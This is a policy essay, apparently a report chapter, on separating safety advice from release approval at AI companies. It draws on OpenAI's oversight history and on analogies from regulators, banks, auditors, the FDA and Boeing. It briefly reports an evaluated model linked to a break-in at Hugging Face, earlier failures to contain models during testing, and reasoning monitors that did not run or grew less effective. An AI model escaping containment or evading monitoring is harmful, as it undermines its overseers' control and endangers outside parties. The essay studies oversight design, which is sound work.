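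*Slaughter* also contains a serious argument against limiting a leader's power to dismiss subordinates. Roberts, quoting an earlier case, wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If one person is in charge, the public knows whom to blame. He added that commissioners protected from dismissal by the president often become more dependent on Congress. Similarly, a head of safety whom the chief executive cannot dismiss will depend on whoever can, possibly a board whose members also want the launch.

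The argument about blame is weaker at a company. Voters can remove a president, but the people an AI model might harm cannot vote out its developer's chief executive. They also need to know what happened before they can blame anyone, and a written recommendation from separate reviewers would help them find out. A chief executive who overrules the recommendation takes a personal risk, particularly if the model later causes harm and the recommendation comes out in court.

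### Two early episodes at OpenAI

Formal oversight has failed at OpenAI on two well-known occasions. Both came before the company's present arrangements, so they are better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how OpenAI works now.

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had used the then unreleased GPT-4 in a test of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft first responded that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and reports that OpenAI's own directors heard about it from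 an employee, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive.

If these accounts are right, the reviewers' independence made no difference, because Microsoft controlled the product and could launch it without them. A release gate needs some practical control over the release, such as over the system that makes a model available to users. The episode is weaker evidence about a chief executive overruling safety staff, because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, went ahead with the launch.

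In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats then. He also said his worries about the company's culture had begun earlier.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a chief executive can be stronger than the rules. But it is also a problem for anyone who would rely on outside authority, because the board was the outside authority. Its members did not report to Altman and could dismiss him, yet they lost to investors and loyal staff. A body whose only power is drastic may be unable to use it. The power to delay one release by a month is much smaller, and may be easier to use for that reason.

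### Two requests for delay

OpenAI has since had a committee with the smaller power to hold back a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The state agreements behind the company's 2025 restructuring also let the committee require safeguards or halt a release.

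Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also held up models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

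This testimony counts against the strongest version of the claim that internal safeguards cannot restrain a chief executive. Directors asked for delays and, by Kolter's account, met no resistance. Their requests for information may have mattered even more. OpenAI does not let its Safety Advisory Group delay a launch by leaving a review unfinished, but the committee above it can apparently delay one just by asking for better data.

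Much of the information needed to judge the two requests is not public. OpenAI has not disclosed which models they concerned, what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted or whether the company changed anything before release. It is also not known how many models the committee reviewed without objecting. If managers already expected to miss the launch date, they would have given up little by agreeing to a delay. Kolter spoke of requests, so it is unclear from his testimony what would have happened if Altman had refused.

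The answer to that last question might be in the committee's contract with the company, but OpenAI has not published it. The coalition points out that the committee's approval right covers "safety and security", and that OpenAI has never publicly explained what that phrase covers.

The committee may also be too small to use its powers often. Its members work part-time, and in September 2026 the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee also relies on managers for information. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases.

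Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and it interprets the gaps in the public record less charitably than the company would. Still, it credits the committee with causing real delays, and OpenAI could resolve most of the group's doubts by publishing a short account of each delay.

### Decisions before the Hugging Face incident

The committee's two requests were about releases, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during internal testing. The table lists the main decisions, based on Not For Private Gain's account of documents from OpenAI and the press.

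| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Known role of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue after linking suspicious activity to it | OpenAI's incident responders advised that stopping it "was not required" | None disclosed |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations, three days after an internal server crashed | OpenAI, which has not named the person | None disclosed |
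| July | Investigate the incident | OpenAI, later with outside investigators | Oversees the investigation, according to OpenAI |
| 18 August | Announce a pause in some training and evaluation | OpenAI, which has not named the person | None disclosed |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | OpenAI, which has not named the person | None disclosed |

The record contains no sign that a safety team asked to stop the tests and Altman overruled it. As far as outsiders know, the responders could have recommended stopping on 27 June but judged it unnecessary. After the server crashed, OpenAI repaired it and carried on. People close to the work seem to have misjudged what they were seeing.

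A sceptic of internal separation could reply that the leadership shapes such judgements in advance by deciding how many people monitor a test, how much delay to tolerate and which problems staff must report upwards. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. A responder with less information and a tight schedule is more likely to let a test continue. This argument is plausible, but nobody has published evidence of what the responders were told or what pressure they felt.

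The committee's role before the break-in became public is unknown. It may not have heard about the earlier failures to contain models during testing. If it did, it either accepted the company's response or asked for changes that OpenAI has not disclosed. The coalition has asked OpenAI to reveal when it told the committee about each incident and what the committee did. The answer would show whether the committee can oversee the company's daily work or only the launches that managers bring to it.

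OpenAI's later changes rely less on one person's judgement in the moment. eWeek reports that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the company now halts the process immediately. Previously, a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. A chief executive could still abolish the rule, but the engineers who operate it would notice, and the chief executive would probably have to act before knowing which test it would interrupt.

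OpenAI has been less strict about its written Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run before finishing the promised update. The coalition complains that the company was improvising safeguards for Astra that the framework should have set out beforehand. The safeguards may well have been good, but apparently nobody inside the company could insist on updating the framework first.

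### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

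OpenAI said it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but it did not disclose the specific reasons. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

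The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments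 to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and checked with his managers throughout.

The two sides may partly agree about the facts of Wang's case. According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting and asked for her access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also mention a rumour about a shared memo meant for the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

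Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that handles dangerous capabilities must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the evidence publicly. But a company that wanted to remove awkward staff could just as easily use a vague charge about confidential information as a pretext.

The procedure is easier to criticise than the decision. The researchers say OpenAI gave them little chance to answer the allegations and did not explain where the limits were. That would make it hard for employees who deal with outside evaluators to know what they must avoid. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups, which is reasonable whichever side is right about the three cases.

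None of the three people dismissed is known to have had a vote on a release. But the people who approve releases need staff to tell them about problems such as the one Korbak had worked on, which was why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. If colleagues conclude that such work could hurt their careers, the Safety Advisory Group may receive blander reports even if its powers stay the same.

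Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. The dismissals therefore came at least partly through the safety organisation itself, so moving safety staff out from under product managers would not have protected him.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. So far that has not happened. In November, OpenAI let METR and three other organisations assess its models. This weakens the suspicion that the company wanted to end outside scrutiny, but we still don't know whether employees now speak less freely to outside assessors.

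An earlier dismissal raised similar doubts. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". In both cases the company gave a reason unrelated to safety, and no independent person has publicly assessed that reason.

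### What banks learned about risk officers

If the head of a company could always defeat internal controls, strong risk departments should make little difference to how much risk the company takes. Banks offer a way to check this, because their chief executives can also overrule and dismiss people, and enough banks publish detailed accounts to compare them.

In the best-known comparison, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. The criteria included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

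Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst five per cent of trading days. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 74 banks, those with high scores in 2006 had bought fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

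Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Many critics want a similar reporting line at AI companies.

It is less clear whether the risk officers caused these results. A cautious chief executive may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time and by using earlier scores to predict later risk. These methods remove differences between banks that never change, but they work less well if a new chief executive strengthens the risk department while also selling the riskiest assets. If the chief executive's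 caution explains the results, the banking evidence would support the view that everything depends on the person at the top.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), however, found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to use more of the new, risky derivatives. Their study covered 1995 to 2010. They suggest that traders policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for watching for risk, and that many risk officers saw their job as increasing returns for shareholders. Both sets of findings can be true, because a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving them much power. An AI company that appoints a head of safety with little authority could end up with engineers who are less careful than before.

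Ellul and Yerramilli's score also depends on seniority as much as on distance from the business. A highly paid risk officer who ranks among the top executives scores well, even if they helped build the bank. By this standard, Anthropic may have done better to make Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer than to appoint an outsider with no influence. The banking studies give more support to making safety officers powerful than to keeping them uninvolved in the business.

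Nobody can repeat these studies on AI companies yet. Only a few firms develop the most capable models, and the disasters that matter most are too rare to compare across firms. An AI company can also go years without learning that its safeguards are weak, whereas a bank's share price reflects its risks every day.

The banks in these studies also had regulators, so the studies do not show what risk officers can achieve in a company that supervises itself. Even with regulators, some risk officers lost disputes with management. In 2005 the British bank HBOS, which needed a rescue three years later, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk. Moore later told Parliament that he had warned the bank about growing too fast. HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them.

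After the crisis, banking supervisors made such dismissals harder to carry out quietly. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advised that the board or its risk committee should approve the removal of a chief risk officer. It also advised that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under this guidance, a chief executive who wants to remove the officer has to persuade the directors first and then explain the decision to someone outside the bank.

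## Whether giving advice biases the later decision

The three positions on separating advice from approval depend partly on how much working on something changes people's later judgement of it. If the effect is large, a company should keep advisers out of release decisions, but if it is small, excluding them would lose their knowledge for little benefit. This is a factual question that neither common sense nor the presumption of honesty in *Withrow* can settle.

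A single case rarely shows whether giving advice biased the later decision. Rotunda describes an airline crash that the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated and publicly blamed on the pilot. Two days later, in a separate proceeding over the pilot's licence, a hearing examiner reached the same conclusion. The pilot appealed to the board, and the members who had published the report upheld his suspension. A federal court accepted this in 1962. The members may have been defending their report, or the pilot may simply have been at fault. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need many decisions, including some by people who had no part in the earlier work.

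They also need to separate the effect of earlier work from the effects of pay and reporting lines, because only the first is a reason to have different people approve releases. The table runs from the setting least like an AI company to the one most like it.

| Who decides | Earlier work on the matter | Money at stake | Who controls their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade commissioners | They voted to bring the case | None directly | Nobody inside the agency |
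| Judges employed by the Securities and Exchange Commission | None | None directly | The agency that brings the case |
| Audit firms that also sell advice | Sometimes they designed the systems they audit | Fees from the client | The client, which can change auditors |
| Drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration | They may help plan the maker's studies | None directly | The agency |
| Boeing employees who certify aircraft | They often work alongside the designers | Their employer's sales | Boeing |

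### Commissioners who judged their own cases

Philip Elman, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought that commissioners who had authorised a case would be reluctant to dismiss it. Dismissal would suggest that they had been wrong to bring the case, rebuff the staff they depended on, and perhaps encourage other companies to break the law. *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (Posner, 1972) tested this idea on more than 1,100 decisions by the FTC and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions.

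The labour board was a useful comparison because it lost its power to bring cases, first in part and then entirely, while the FTC continued to both bring and decide them. Until October 1942, the board's members formally approved every complaint. Regional directors then took over most of them, and in 1947 Congress gave the whole job to a general counsel appointed by the president. If Elman was right, the board should have dismissed more cases as it lost control over which ones to bring.

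In Posner's sample, the board dismissed 12 per cent of contested cases entirely between 1938 and 1941, 24 per cent between 1943 and 1947, and 18 per cent between 1949 and 1969. The rise after 1942 fits Elman's theory, but the fall after 1947 does not. The FTC, which never separated the two jobs, dismissed a slightly larger share of its cases than the board did in both halves of the period.

The sample left out cases that a hearing examiner had dismissed and nobody had appealed. When Posner added them, using the board's annual reports, the dismissal rate rose from 13 per cent in 1943–47 to 23 per cent in 1948–52, which appears to fit Elman's view much better. But the number of contested cases had also grown by about half while the board's resources had barely increased, so the board may have been bringing weaker cases with less preparation.

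A low dismissal rate doesn't by itself show that an agency is biased, because an agency that brings only strong cases will dismiss few of them even if it judges them fairly. An AI company's approval rate would be just as hard to interpret, since a high rate could mean that the reviewers are lenient or that the models are good.

Posner also made a comparison within the FTC that addresses the question of earlier involvement more directly. Some of the commissioners who decided a case had been in office when the commission brought it, and others had joined later. Between 1946 and 1965, the commission dismissed 25 of 124 cases (20 per cent) when at least three members of the deciding majority had been in office at the start, and 26 of 99 (26 per cent) when two or fewer had.

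The difference is in the direction Elman predicted, but it is not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 points in that direction to about 5 points in the other, so there may be no bias at all or enough to worry about.

Dissenting votes suggest the opposite. Commissioners who had been in office when a complaint was issued dissented 13 times in favor of dismissing it and only four times in favor of upholding it. Posner could not find out how they had voted on issuing the complaint, so some of the 13 votes may have come from people who had opposed the case from the start.

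Posner concluded, with some caution, that combining the two jobs did not bias the agencies' decisions. One reason may be that dismissing cases did commissioners little harm. He found that Congress and the agencies' critics paid more attention to the agencies' record in the appeal courts and the number of cases they handled than to the number they dismissed. In 1965 the FTC dismissed 60 per cent of its contested antitrust cases. An AI company's reviewers may face different incentives if their managers hold launch delays against them.

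Later figures are less reassuring about the FTC. In 1989 a committee of the American Bar Association accepted the FTC's combined roles, partly because it had dismissed more than 40 per cent of its antitrust complaints on the merits during the 1980s. Durkin (2013), in *Rates of Dismissal in FTC Competition Cases from 1950-2011*, checked this against 621 decisions, excluding settled cases. The dismissal rate was 38 per cent in the 1980s but between 14 and 21 per cent in the other decades before 2000. From 2000 to 2011 the FTC decided 20 cases and dismissed none on the merits.

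Durkin also looked at cases brought under one president and decided by a commission under a president of the other party. Across the Eisenhower, Kennedy–Johnson and Reagan administrations, the commission dismissed 23 per cent of these inherited cases and 14 per cent of the rest. Most of the difference came from the Kennedy–Johnson years, when the rates were 19 and 6 per cent. The difference was not significant under the other two administrations.

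Durkin treats this as possible evidence of political influence. It would also fit Elman's theory, since the new commissioners had no complaint of their own to defend. The figures fit both explanations because a change of party usually brings in new people as well as new policies. Similarly, a new head of safety who finds fault with a predecessor's filter might see it more clearly or just have different priorities.

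The larger doubt about both studies is that commissioners had little earlier involvement in the cases. They voted to bring cases their staff had prepared, which is much less work than building a safeguard over several months. The agency studies also test for harshness, not leniency.

### The home advantage of the SEC's judges

The dispute over the SEC's in-house judges is more about who employed them than about their earlier work. The judges had not investigated the cases they heard, but they worked for the agency that brought those cases. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC seek fines from any firm or individual before these judges. Previously, the SEC had to go to federal court to fine anyone who was not registered with it.

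The Wall Street Journal then found that the SEC won against 90 per cent of defendants in contested cases before its own judges and 69 per cent in federal court from October 2010 to March 2015, according to JD Supra's *The SEC Justifies its Home Court Advantage*. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that an update to September 2015 put the rates at 86 and 70 per cent. Defendants cited the newspaper's work in lawsuits, and members of Congress used it to support new bills.

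Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, found almost no difference between the SEC's success rates in court and before its own judges. She studied enforcement actions that the SEC filed between fiscal years 2007 and 2015, excluding groups that would distort the comparison, such as defendants whom a court had already found liable and who had little chance of winning a second case. Most of the remaining 8,021 defendants settled. Among those whose cases a judge or jury decided, the SEC won 88 per cent in court and 90 per cent before its own judges.

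The newspaper had left out summary judgments, in which a court decides a case without a trial. Most of the SEC's cases that reach a judge's decision end this way. The agency also took most of its insider-trading and accounting-fraud cases to court, which are harder to win in any forum. Once Velikonja included summary judgments or allowed for the type of case, the gap disappeared.

The SEC's inspector general also found no evidence to support the allegations that the judges were biased (Carton 2016). Zaring read five years of the judges' opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs* and considered them unbiased.

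Velikonja warns against concluding that who hears a case makes no difference. The SEC chose where to file, and if it sent weaker cases to its own judges, equal success rates could hide a real advantage. Helland and Vojta (2023) tried to address this problem in *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage*. They used the text of the cases to estimate which ones the 2010 law was likely to affect, then compared how those cases and the others changed after the law passed.

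They found that the law made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle, 36 points more likely to receive a penalty other than a fine, and 24 points less likely to be fined. Defendants may have settled because they expected to lose before the agency's judges, or because the SEC offered them easier terms. The drop in fines somewhat supports the second explanation. Either way, the law mainly affected cases that never reached a judge's decision, so a comparison of success rates would miss its main effect.

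An AI company that counted only refusals would miss some of a reviewer's influence. A product team that expects a strict reviewer may drop a risky feature before asking for approval, and one that expects a friendly reviewer may keep it. The reviewer could approve every launch in both cases and still have a large effect on what the company releases.

### Auditors who also sold advice

Auditors check a company's accounts and state publicly whether they are reliable. In the 1990s the large audit firms also earned a great deal by advising the companies they audited, sometimes on the systems that produced the accounts. This arrangement is closer to the double role of AI safety staff, because the same firm helped with the work and then approved it.

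In November 2000 the SEC barred auditors from providing some services, including bookkeeping, to the companies they audited. It also required public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes a sample of 3,074 nonfinancial companies that researchers built from the first disclosures, in early 2001.

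In that 2002 study, *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson looked for signs that managers had adjusted their accounts to look better. One sign was profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will not pay. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less.

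The main doubt is that companies that buy a lot of advice differ from those that buy little. A company that is growing fast or in trouble may need more consulting and also have unusual accounts. Ashbaugh and colleagues repeated the tests in 2003 and got different results on accruals after adjusting for each company's performance. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts, and concluded that the original findings depended on choices in the research design.

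DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, measured the auditor's own behaviour more directly. An auditor that doubts a company can stay in business is supposed to say so in a "going concern" opinion. Clients dislike these opinions because they can frighten lenders, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. The study found no significant association between these opinions and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. It suggests that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client.

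Safety engineers at AI companies do not face the same risks as auditors. Investors can sue an audit firm that misses a fraud, and its other clients may leave. An engineer who approves a weak filter is unlikely to be sued personally, and outsiders may never learn who approved it. Auditors' good behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how these engineers behave.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, come closest to testing whether people are lenient towards their own work, because they separated fees by type of service. Using fees from 1995 to 2000, they asked whether companies that bought more of each service were more likely to restate their accounts, meaning correct figures they had already published. According to a news summary, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, the sample included 382 companies that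 restated and 443 similar ones that did not.

The service most like building a safeguard was designing and installing a client's financial information systems, since the firm would later audit the figures those systems produced. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and fees for this work or for internal audit work, but they did find some link with fees for a category of unspecified services. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors were less likely to restate, perhaps because what the auditors learned from the tax work improved the audit.

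The tax result is probably the best evidence in this literature for letting advisers approve. But restatements are an imperfect measure of leniency, because somebody has to discover an error before a company can correct it. If auditors overlooked mistakes in systems they had designed, some might never have been found, and the accounts would have counted as sound.

Before this result was available, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in the wake of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 201 bans audit firms from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal audit work. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The ban applies however small the fee, so it addresses auditors judging their own work as well as their dependence on the client's money.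 Kinney and colleagues found no significant harm from two of the services the Act prohibits.

Regulators restricted tax work further in 2005 and 2006, and some companies sharply reduced what they bought from their auditors. In *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, Lennox compared these companies with others that the rules had hardly affected, before and after the change. He found no difference in accounting misstatements or going-concern opinions. This design is stronger than comparing high and low fees because the drop in purchases was caused by a new rule rather than by the company's own circumstances.

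Not everyone agrees. *Audit Quality Effects of PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions* changed the methods to identify more accurately which companies had used the restricted services, and reports some evidence that the rules worked. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher fees for other services did reduce going-concern opinions around the time of the 2002 act, when restatements were also higher. Audit quality seems to have improved afterwards, but the act also introduced government inspections of audit firms, so the ban on services may not be the only cause.

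The audit studies suggest that any effect of selling advice is modest or limited to certain services and periods. They are weaker evidence about individuals who approve their own work, because a large audit firm can send one team to design a system and another to audit it. Much of this research covers firms that both advised and audited, but different people within them may already have done each job.

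### Experiments on unconscious bias

Experiments can avoid the problem that different companies buy different services, because the researcher assigns the roles. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described two such experiments in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In one, students read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did.

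The researchers then asked the students acting as auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value and promised to reward accuracy, but the gap remained. If the students had only been trying to please their clients, it should have disappeared once they could earn more by being objective. They seem to have believed their own biased figures. Moore, Bazerman and Lloyd Tanlu reached the same conclusion in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010).

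In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting questions. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside party. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

The main doubt is how well imagined clients represent real ones. The participants did not risk a lawsuit or damage to their reputation, and DeFond and colleagues think those risks keep real auditors honest. But the participants also had only minutes to become attached to the client, and a real auditor's attachment could be much stronger.

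Participants in these experiments had only been told whose side they were on. They had not designed or advised on anything, though the experiments are often cited against letting the same person advise and approve. If being told whose side they are on is enough to change people's private judgement, having a colleague from another project approve a filter instead of the engineer who built it will remove only part of the bias, since both work for the company that wants the launch. The result therefore supports outside review at least as much as it supports separation within a company.

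### Approvers who worked beside the maker

The closest parallels to staff at an AI company are regulators' staff who worked with a manufacturer and manufacturers' staff who worked for a regulator. Researchers have not studied either group as carefully as they have studied auditors. The evidence comes from investigations of failures, so it is little help in estimating how often similar arrangements go well.

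In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show a benefit at the high dose and the other did not. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then worked with Biogen to analyse the results and plan a route to approval. In 2022 staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over twelve months. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, criticised the agency for failing to keep proper records of many of these contacts.

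The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, who met in November 2020. The FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed with the document's favourable conclusions. Ten of the eleven advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 anyway, because the drug removed a protein from the brain and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients.

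The Aduhelm case is unusually useful for separating the three influences. Biogen did not pay the FDA's reviewers or control their promotions, although fees from drug companies fund much of the agency's reviewing. Some of the people who had worked closely with Biogen supported the drug, while the advisers, who had not worked closely with the company, rejected the drug after looking at much of the same evidence. This is what we would expect if working with a company makes reviewers lenient.

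Other factors could explain the approval. FDA officials may have been hopeful about the drug before the collaboration began, which could be why they put so much effort into it. Patients with few other treatments were also asking for approval. An internal FDA review found that the contacts had exceeded the norm in some respects but were appropriate in the circumstances. Agency staff often advise companies on their trials and do not go on to approve the drug against the advice of almost every outside expert, so one case cannot show how much the collaboration affected the decision.

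At Boeing, the main problem seems to have been the reporting line. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the company's employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. These employees have a duty to the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides on their careers. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led the US House transportation committee to investigate.

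In its 2020 report, the committee published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases where authorised employees knew of safety concerns that did not reach the FAA.

The survey measured what people felt, so it cannot show how many approvals the pressure changed. Employees with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. Still, the second figure is troubling even if every approval was sound, because a regulator that relies on these employees needs them to report pressure.

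Boeing later changed who managed them. In 2024 an expert panel that the FAA convened under a law passed after the crashes found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. An AI company could have the same problem if its product managers no longer supervised the reviewers but still influenced their bonuses.

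Separating advisers from approvers would have helped more at the FDA than at Boeing. The FDA could have asked staff who had not worked with Biogen to write the assessment, but a Boeing employee with no earlier role in a design would still have worked for Boeing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have both problems, with members who were involved in the work earlier and who are employed by the company under review.

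### A blind second review of past releases

No comparable study of an AI company appears to exist. A company could conduct one using its own files, but outsiders could hardly do so because they do not know who advised on which safeguard or what each reviewer thought of it.

Suppose OpenAI collected the evidence behind several years of decisions about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Someone uninvolved in those decisions would remove the names of the models and authors, the dates, the recommendations and any mention of what happened after release. Two or three qualified people who had never worked on the models would then separately read each file and answer the question the Safety Advisory Group had faced, such as whether a filter was strong enough for the model to be released.

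If the blind reviewers were stricter than the group, that would suggest the group had been lenient, but it would not explain why. To find out, the company would need to know each member's original view, whether they had worked on the safeguard, whom they reported to and what they stood to gain from the launch. It could then compare members who judged the same safeguard. This avoids the main weakness of dismissal rates, because differences in safeguard quality could not explain a gap between those members.

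If members who had advised on a filter rated it more highly than colleagues with the same manager and similar shares, and the blind reviewers agreed with the colleagues, that would be good evidence for keeping advisers out of approval. If the gap appeared only among members who reported to an executive responsible for the launch, the company should change the reporting line and could still let advisers take part in approval. If everyone inside the company was more lenient than the blind reviewers, whether or not they had advised, reassigning staff would not help much, and the case for outside approval would be stronger.

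The people who built a safeguard might also rate it highly because they understand it better. The company could check this against later results. If users soon got past filters that the builders had approved and the blind reviewers had doubted, the builders were probably biased. If those filters held, the builders' knowledge probably helped them judge correctly. Serious failures are rare, so the company could also add some files with planted faults and see who noticed them.

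A blind reviewer who reads only a report by the safeguard's builders will miss whatever it leaves out. Some reviewers should get the raw test results, or a chance to rerun the tests. Comparing them with reviewers who saw only the report would show how much bias the report introduces before anyone votes.

If uninvolved members approved 70 per cent of safeguards and involved members approved 85 per cent, the study would need roughly 120 independent judgements from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Comparing people on the same safeguard might reduce that number somewhat. No company has launched that many major models, but each launch involves several capabilities and safeguards, and companies could pool their results without revealing the details of any model.

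OpenAI's records of its advisory group's decisions may not include what each member thought before the discussion. The company could start asking members now to write down a private judgement before they meet. For future launches, when two specialists are equally qualified, it could choose at random which one helps the product team and which one stays away until the review, then ask both for a written assessment. If specialists volunteered instead, those who helped with a launch might have been more optimistic about it from the start, which would skew the comparison.

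## What separation costs in knowledge and time

If a company keeps safety advisers out of release approval, whoever replaces them may know less and take longer, so even clear evidence that advisers are lenient would not settle whether to exclude them. Supporters of combined roles argue that the people who worked on a model understand it best. How much a company loses by excluding them depends on how much of that understanding a reviewer can get another way, and how quickly.

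Engineers can easily hand over test results and design documents, but they have a harder time passing on which tests they abandoned, which results surprised them and which fixes were compromises.

*Administrative Separation of Functions* (Mintz, 1998) describes a 1980 court case about this difficulty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces American workplace-safety rules, had held long hearings on exposure to lead. Before deciding on the final rule, the head of OSHA consulted the staff attorney who had represented the agency at those hearings. An association of lead companies objected to the consultation because the attorney was an advocate.

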